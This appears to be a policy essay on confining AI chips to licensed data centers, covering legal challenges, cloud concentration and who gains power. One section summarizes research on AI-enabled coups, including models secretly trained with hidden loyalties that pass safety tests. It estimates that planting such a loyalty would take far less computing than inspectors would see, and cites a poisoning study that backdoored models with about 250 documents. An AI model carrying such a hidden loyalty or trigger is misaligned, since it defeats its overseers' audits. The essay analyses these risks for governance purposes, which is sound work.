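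A newer dispute concerned bump stocks, which make a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In 2018 the government ordered owners to destroy or surrender them without payment. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, reasoning that federal law already prohibited machine guns when the owners bought the devices. The Supreme Court struck down the order in 2024 because bump stocks did not meet the legal definition of a machine gun. Chip owners would have a better claim to compensation than bump-stock owners had, since buying an H100 is clearly legal today. Forcing them to move their chips to someone else's building looks closer to the raisin case than to the eagle-feather case, but no court has decided a closely similar case.

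The government would probably owe little compensation for other parts of confinement. A ban on future purchases takes nothing that anyone already owns. Limits on training runs would usually leave the chips with other profitable uses, and courts seldom order compensation in such cases. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that gave union organizers access to farms without compensation for the owners, but said governments may generally require access for inspections as a condition of a license. A large data center that stayed where it was would therefore have a weaker claim than the start-up.

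The Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches would also complicate surprise inspections. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection the owner refused. If the Senate attached the same condition to MIRI's treaty, officials would have only 24 hours to get a warrant, and they would need enough evidence to persuade a judge to issue it.

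### Does a limit on chips restrict speech?

The argument that computing is speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required an export license to put the code online. Bernstein sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, could be protected speech. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, with no firm deadline or proper court review. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

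Another appeals court partly agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code but noting that the government has more room to regulate what code does. Judges usually apply a middle standard to rules of that kind. The government must have an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and may not restrict much more speech than necessary.

A limit of 16 H100s restricts speech less directly than a rule against publishing code, because the Bozeman start-up could still write and publish whatever it liked and run programs on its remaining chips. The start-up's best precedent may be a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, so only a handful of papers paid it. Start-ups could argue that they need chips as newspapers need paper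 and ink. But Minnesota had singled out the press, while a chip limit would also cover weather forecasting and drug design.

National security arguments would help the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and deferred heavily to the government's evidence. A chip limit would probably pass the same test.

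The other restrictions in MIRI's treaty are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. Inspectors would approve or reject training runs in advance, which resembles the licensing that the Bernstein panel condemned. A ban on publishing AI research would restrict speech directly, and license terms requiring model weights to be kept secret would raise the unsettled question of whether a file of numbers that nobody can read counts as speech. A court could therefore let officials move the chips but strike down some of their controls on how people use them.

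### Should anyone have a right to own computing?

Keith Ammon, who sponsored the New Hampshire bill, goes further than the courts have. In Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*, he compares logic gates, the basic circuits of a computer, to letters of the alphabet. On this view, the government needs as good a reason to restrict combinations of logic gates as it does to restrict combinations of letters. The analogy fits a ban on particular programs fairly well, but it fits confinement less well, because a 16-chip limit restricts how much hardware someone may keep in one place, whatever it runs.

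Barkley and Chinault, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, make a more practical case. They want governments to punish harmful conduct instead of restricting tools, and point out that fraud remains illegal when someone commits it with AI. They also warn against limits that would leave people dependent on central cloud providers, and give the example of a family that needs special approval for a home server. No current proposal goes that far, but the worry is reasonable, since MIRI's limit could fall to the level of home computers as algorithms improve.

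ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) adds that the burden of proof should fall on the government. This is attractive as a check on a town that wants to ban software it dislikes, but it is riskier when the harm might be irreversible, because proof could arrive too late to prevent it.

Critics can also point out that Americans need permission to have many dangerous things. Anyone buying dynamite needs a federal license or permit, and laboratories must register to keep anthrax. Even an explicit constitutional right doesn't always prevent a ban. The Second Amendment protects gun ownership, yet since 1986 federal law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns.

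Supporters of a right to compute have as their best answer that computers have far more harmless uses than dynamite, including writing, studying and organizing. But people rarely need sixteen H100s for any of those things. A more important difference is that dynamite's danger is well known, while nobody has shown that a cluster of 17 H100s is comparably dangerous. If someone did, a special right to own one would be hard to defend.

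Another objection is that these laws mainly help large companies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' concern that the laws will stop states and towns from regulating big AI projects. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from a group that defends local governments' powers, notes that most of the bills apply their high standard even to local fees and conditions. Montana's exception for data-center nuisances partly answers the objection, since a town could still act against noise. But the act gives a company with 100,000 chips the same protection as a student with two. Lawmakers worried about confinement could have protected small owners without limiting towns' power over giant data centers.

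### Britain's handgun ban

A ban would face fewer legal obstacles in Britain. Parliament banned almost all private handguns in 1997, after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. Owners surrendered about 162,000 handguns, and the government paid for them.

Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, a gun distributor, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the ban had destroyed much of its business. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property but lets governments control its use in the general interest if they strike a fair balance between the public's interests and the owner's. In 2000 the court dismissed the complaint. It held that future income was not property the company already owned, and that Britain had struck a fair balance.

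A British start-up with 24 H100s could expect similar treatment. It would have a strong claim to compensation for chips the government took, but a weak one for lost business. British judges could declare a confinement law incompatible with human rights, but they could not strike down an act of Parliament. The start-up would then have to persuade Parliament to change the law, or take its case to the European Court of Human Rights.

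## Who gains power when computing is centralized

Confining high-end computing to licensed data centers would give power to the authority that grants the licenses and to the companies that hold them. A start-up without a license would have to do its high-end computing in a licensed company's data center. The company could turn it away, and the government could order the company to do so. A few people within the authority or the companies might end up with most of this power. The countries where the data centers stand would also gain some, because their police can enter the buildings.

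Most chips would stay with their present owners, since five companies already have 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The bigger change would be that a customer turned away by a provider could no longer buy a large cluster instead. A government blacklist could also prevent that customer from using other providers.

### Licenses as political leverage

Governments have used licenses against their critics before. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon predicted on tape that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its owner needed to renew television licenses. Within months, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licenses but had heavy legal costs. In 2007 Venezuela refused to renew the license of RCTV, a television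 network critical of President Hugo Chávez. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the refusal had violated freedom of expression, but RCTV did not get its frequency back.

With data centers, officials would more likely pressure an operator about one of its customers, which can happen even without licensing. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks shortly after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff asked the company about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. WikiLeaks moved to European servers. If Amazon had needed Lieberman's colleagues to renew a license, it would have had even more reason to take the inquiry seriously.

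Competition protects customers as long as companies decide separately. Suppose each of three cloud companies turns away one applicant in ten, for unrelated reasons:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three providers each independently refused a tenth of applicants, only one applicant in a thousand would be refused by all three. If all three had to follow the same government blacklist, and it named a tenth of applicants, the figure would be one in ten. The figure for real companies falls somewhere in between, because they fear the same regulators and often distrust the same people. Ansari counts a customer's ability to spread work across providers as a weakness of identity checks, but that ability also protects someone whom one provider has refused unfairly.

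The leverage is limited because a newspaper or an opposition party could keep its own hardware under MIRI's treaty. Such organizations rarely need more than the treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, which can run the best open-weight models. AI developers, research institutes and large companies would be much more exposed, and so would smaller organizations if the threshold fell.

Foreign governments are already exposed to American chip policy. *Washington* (2026), an article in the trade publication Capacity about the American draft rule of March 2026, reports that governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to national AI programs. They planned much of that spending on the assumption that they can buy Nvidia chips, even in programs meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

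### The companies that would hold the licenses

Three American companies receive most of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. The newest figures come from Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, and cover all rented computing, of which AI chips are only a part:

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
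| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The top three cloud providers had a combined 61 percent of the market in 2026. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their share at 61 percent in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025, so it has barely changed while the market has more than doubled. Newcomers have done well. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, had 3 percent, and Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2 percent each.

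Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points. For the world market in 2026:

26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293

All the smaller companies together add less than 100, so the world market is only moderately concentrated. Europe is different. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied the market for infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) put Amazon and Microsoft at 30 to 40 percent each in 2024 and Google at 5 to 10 percent. Even the lowest values give:

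30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825

The CMA concluded that competition was not working well. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch providers in a year, partly because providers charge fees for moving data out and partly because each cloud works differently. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. If prices were 5 percent too high, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. The CMA recommended an investigation that could lead to special conduct rules for both companies. Large technology companies disputed the findings, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*.

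These findings apply only partly to AI chips. The CMA found that AI had not yet changed competition in the cloud much, because few customers rented AI chips and most of those who did were AI developers. A developer who rents 20,000 chips also has more bargaining power than a small online shop.

Licensing could make the market harder to enter. CoreWeave and SpaceX were able to buy chips first and look for customers afterwards, but under confinement a newcomer would need approval before installing its first large cluster. Inspectors would also prefer a few big sites to many small ones. The Diffusion Rule of 2025, which used a system of approved operators, favored large American companies for similar reasons.

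The most difficult cases would involve customers who compete with their cloud provider. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI models, so a start-up with a better model might have to rent chips from one of them. The CMA documented a related problem in software, where Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. A company with that kind of advantage can make a rival's product more expensive instead of refusing to supply it.

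### When a provider cuts off a customer

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultant. Microsoft's terms of service forbid such surveillance.

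On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The reviewers had read Microsoft's own business records and messages, but not the customer's files.

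The cut-off appears to have come after the recordings were moved. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes The Guardian's report that the unit, known as Unit 8200, appeared to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

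Microsoft acted only after journalists had found sources outside the company, and Smith acknowledged that those sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Licensed data centers would have the same difficulty unless inspectors could read customers' files. The unit could also apparently move to another provider. Under confinement, a regulator could have ordered every operator to refuse it. Many people would welcome that in this case, but a regulator could use the same power against a human rights group.

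Other customers have needed more time to recover. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before taking it offline. A judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler returned about five weeks later with another host. In July 2025 Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft email and office software after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi and got its services back in about a week.

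These customers needed ordinary servers or software. A company that lost 5,000 H100s during a training run would have much more trouble renting replacements, even without a blacklist.

### A few people inside the company or government

Sometimes one person makes the decision. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. A company's owner was deciding whether an army could communicate. By Haranas' figures, SpaceX is now also the world's sixth-largest cloud provider.

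Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let such a small group take over a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running. Those people can refuse, and their refusal has stopped coups. If AI could do their jobs, the plotters would no longer need them. The argument describes three ways this could happen:

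- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains models to serve a hidden master. The models pass their safety tests, the army or government adopts them, and they later act on the plotters' behalf.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

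The effect of confinement on these routes depends on whether it comes with a ban on large training runs:

| Route to power | Under MIRI's treaty | Under licensing that allows frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Harder with future models, but governments keep today's | Easier if officials can reserve chips for themselves |
| Secret loyalty | Slightly harder | Depends on who may audit the models |
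| Exclusive access | Much harder while the ban holds | Easier, because fewer groups could build a rival model |

The treaty is weakest against secret loyalties. Inspectors would see the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, but planting a loyalty might take much less than that. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would need:

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

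That is about 1/2,400 of the reporting limit. No one knows whether so little text could create a loyalty that survives testing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could make models of various sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, but that behavior is much simpler than loyalty.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. Licensing could make the audits compulsory. But independent suppliers would be harder to find if one authority decided which companies could operate.

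Confinement would also help someone plotting a coup, because each government, to comply with the treaty, would have moved its country's large clusters into guarded sites and registered every chip. A president who left the treaty illegally would know where all of them were. Scher and colleagues consider this kind of sudden breakout mainly as a danger to other countries, and answer that those countries could disable the sites. Disabling the sites might stop a coup that depended on training a new model, but it would be a dangerous way to rescue the host country's citizens.

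### The countries where the machines stand

A host country can search a data center, cut off its electricity or nationalize it. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) mapped where the big cloud companies offer AI chips and divided the world into countries with chips suited to training models, those with chips more useful for running finished models, and "compute deserts" with none. In 2025 the New York Times, using the Oxford researchers' data, counted only 32 countries with specialized AI data centers.

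Computing power is even more unevenly distributed than data center buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing capacity in its dataset and China had 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the United States and China are clearly ahead of other countries.

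A country can host and inspect a data center without fully controlling it, because the operator may be subject to another country's law. The Israeli recordings were stored in the Netherlands, but Microsoft, based in Washington State, decided to disable the account. In Haranas' list, American companies received at least 74 percent of world cloud spending, much of it for machines in other countries, and American courts can order these companies to hand over data stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

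Under MIRI's treaty, each member would keep its chips in its own declared sites, so a small country would not have to send them to the United States. But a country with only a few modest clusters might find a monitored site too expensive and rent computing power abroad instead. Its universities would then depend on a foreign operator and a foreign government, as India's weather service depended on American guards for its Cray.

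### A council of two

The treaty would give the most formal power to the United States and China, the two initial members of its Executive Council, because either could block a decision. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members and none has a veto. The council would also appoint the head of the Technical Body and could dismiss them, and council members would pay the regular budget. Other countries could join the council later or attend discussions by invitation.

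The vetoes do provide some protection. Washington could not use the Technical Body to shut down Chinese industry, or grant its own companies an exemption that Beijing opposed. Each government would also have a strong motive to expose the other's secret training runs, which would make it harder for a plotter to build a new model unnoticed.

The safeguards would do less to protect everyone other than the United States and China. Suppose a university in Brazil wanted to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse permission. Only member states could use the dispute process, so the university would first have to persuade Brazil's government to take up its case.

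The United States and China would also have little reason to protect each other's citizens. The treaty mainly restricts training, so either government could use existing models to monitor its own population without breaking those limits, and the other might be content to let it.

The need for consensus also makes the rules hard to relax. If the 16-chip limit turned out to be stricter than necessary, either government alone could keep it in place. Even an emergency change would lapse after 30 days without both governments' consent. A country that was behind in AI might well prefer to keep the limit because it would also restrict its rival.

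### Why supporters think confinement could reduce concentration

Supporters argue that a few companies already have a lot of power, and that licensing would attach public duties to it. Amazon could cut off Parler at a day's notice because their contract and American law allowed it. A license could require cloud companies to give customers notice and reasons and to treat them equally, which the companies currently have little obligation to do. It could also require them to publish how often they turn customers away.

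Scher and colleagues think that without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. If the system obeyed them, those people could have a permanent advantage over every government and army. Compared with that, a register of chips and some intrusive inspections look mild. Scher and colleagues also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear plants, restricts some research and conducts extensive surveillance. They would limit new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among countries.

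This argument is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon. But it supports the ban on large training runs much more directly than it supports moving small clusters, because 17 H100s are not enough to make their owner one of those ten people. The point about public duties has a similar gap, because a government can impose duties on Amazon without stopping a university from owning 24 chips.

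Supporters can answer that small private machines are not much of a check on power anyway. A comparison between a million gaming cards and one large data center shows how far that is true. By MIRI's estimate, it takes three to ten home computers to match an H100:

1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 H100s

1,000,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 333,000 H100s

Musk's Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs. If each counts as one H100, the two sides have roughly equal raw capacity.

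Chips in separate homes are far from equal to chips in a data center when they have to work together. To train a model with 100 billion parameters, the chips must repeatedly exchange updates of about 200 gigabytes each, at 16 bits per parameter. The table shows how long one update takes to send. The home connection speed is an assumption, and the middle row uses the minimum speed at which separate machines count as one cluster under the treaty.

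| Connection | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 25 megabits per second | 18 hours |
| Treaty's networking test | 25 gigabits per second | 64 seconds |
| Typical data center link for one H100 | 400 gigabits per second | 4 seconds |

Researchers have found ways for computers to exchange updates hundreds of times less often. That could reduce the average delay to a few minutes, but a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory still couldn't hold the model. Each copy would need at least seven cards just for its weights, and several times more for training. An organizer would also have to persuade a million owners to join and keep their computers running.

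Home computers do much better at work that splits into independent pieces. In 2020 volunteers lent Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, so many machines that by its own count it was faster than any single supercomputer. A million cards could likewise run a million separate copies of a 40-billion-parameter model. The data center could run 12,500 copies of a terabyte-sized model, each serving many users at once.

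A single graphics card gives its owner almost no power over anyone else, and a million of them in separate homes would be a poor way to build a frontier model. They matter politically because nobody controls them all. A government could take over a data center with one court order, but it would have to search a million homes to seize the cards.

MIRI's treaty would not restrict those cards. It would eliminate independent clusters of intermediate size, such as those at universities and mid-sized companies. These are too small to threaten a government but large enough to test a company's claims about its model, or to keep a service running after a cloud company stops hosting it. Where power is concerned, losing these clusters is the best argument against a low threshold, and supporters have not really answered it.

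### Safeguards with a record elsewhere

**An independent licensing body.** In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members serve fixed terms, with no more than three from one party. The split ended a conflict of interest and lasted half a century. But fixed terms protect a regulator only if courts enforce them, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. AI chip policy starts from a worse position, since the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the American rule of November 2026.

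**Rules that users help to make.** Garrido-Merchán would draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. The arrangements that lasted tended to have monitors who answered to the users, cheap local ways to settle disputes, and penalties that started small. They also tended to let most people affected by the rules help change them. A university computing center could copy much of this, but that would be harder in a national licensing system, where the users are competitors and strangers. The treaty's two-member council is close to the opposite of these arrangements.

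**Notice and appeal.** British rules that took effect in April 2026 generally require banks to give customers 90 days' notice and a reason before closing a newly opened account, with exceptions for suspected crime. It is too early to judge the results. RCTV's appeal took eight years, too long to be of much use, while Nayara's lawsuit helped because the company was still in business when the service returned. Ninety days' notice would be far too long if inspectors suspected a dangerous training run. They could pause that job at once, let the customer keep its data and other work, and hold a hearing within days.

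Licensed data centers could be required to serve everyone on equal terms. Congress banned unjust discrimination by railroads in 1887, but court rulings left the regulator with little control over rates until Congress passed a stronger law in 1906. Natural gas is a more encouraging precedent. American pipeline companies used to sell gas as well as carry it, so they had reasons to favor their own. In 1992 the federal energy regulator made them separate the two businesses, and customers could then buy gas from competing producers and pay the pipeline for transport. The equivalent for AI would be to separate licensed data centers from the companies that develop models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would strongly oppose this, but without separation a regulator would have to detect subtle favoritism in prices, waiting times and access to the newest chips.

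**Divided control keys.** Several people or governments could each hold part of the key that approves a job or disables a chip. The internet's address system has worked this way since 2010. At least three of seven trusted volunteers from different countries must take part before staff can use the master key that protects the system's top level. This has worked reliably, apart from a few days' delay in 2020 when a safe wouldn't open. But those volunteers all want the internet to function, while rival governments might withhold their parts to gain an advantage. Divided keys also can't stop a host country from cutting the power. Ansari warns that one design, placing a single guard processor between the AI chip and the outside world, would create a single point of failure.

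Publicly owned computers, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, give researchers an alternative to Amazon or Google, but they offer no protection against the government that owns them.

**Expiry dates** have worked in American surveillance law. In 2015 the approaching expiry of a section of the Patriot Act pushed Congress to end the bulk collection of phone records, and in 2020 the section lapsed because Congress failed to renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, and they leave open the exact conditions for lifting them. A fixed end date would worry them because governments could prepare to race on the day it arrived. A law could instead let the rules on small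 clusters expire every few years while the ban on the largest training runs stayed in force. Officials would then have to show regularly that the rules were still needed for clusters as small as a university's 24 chips.
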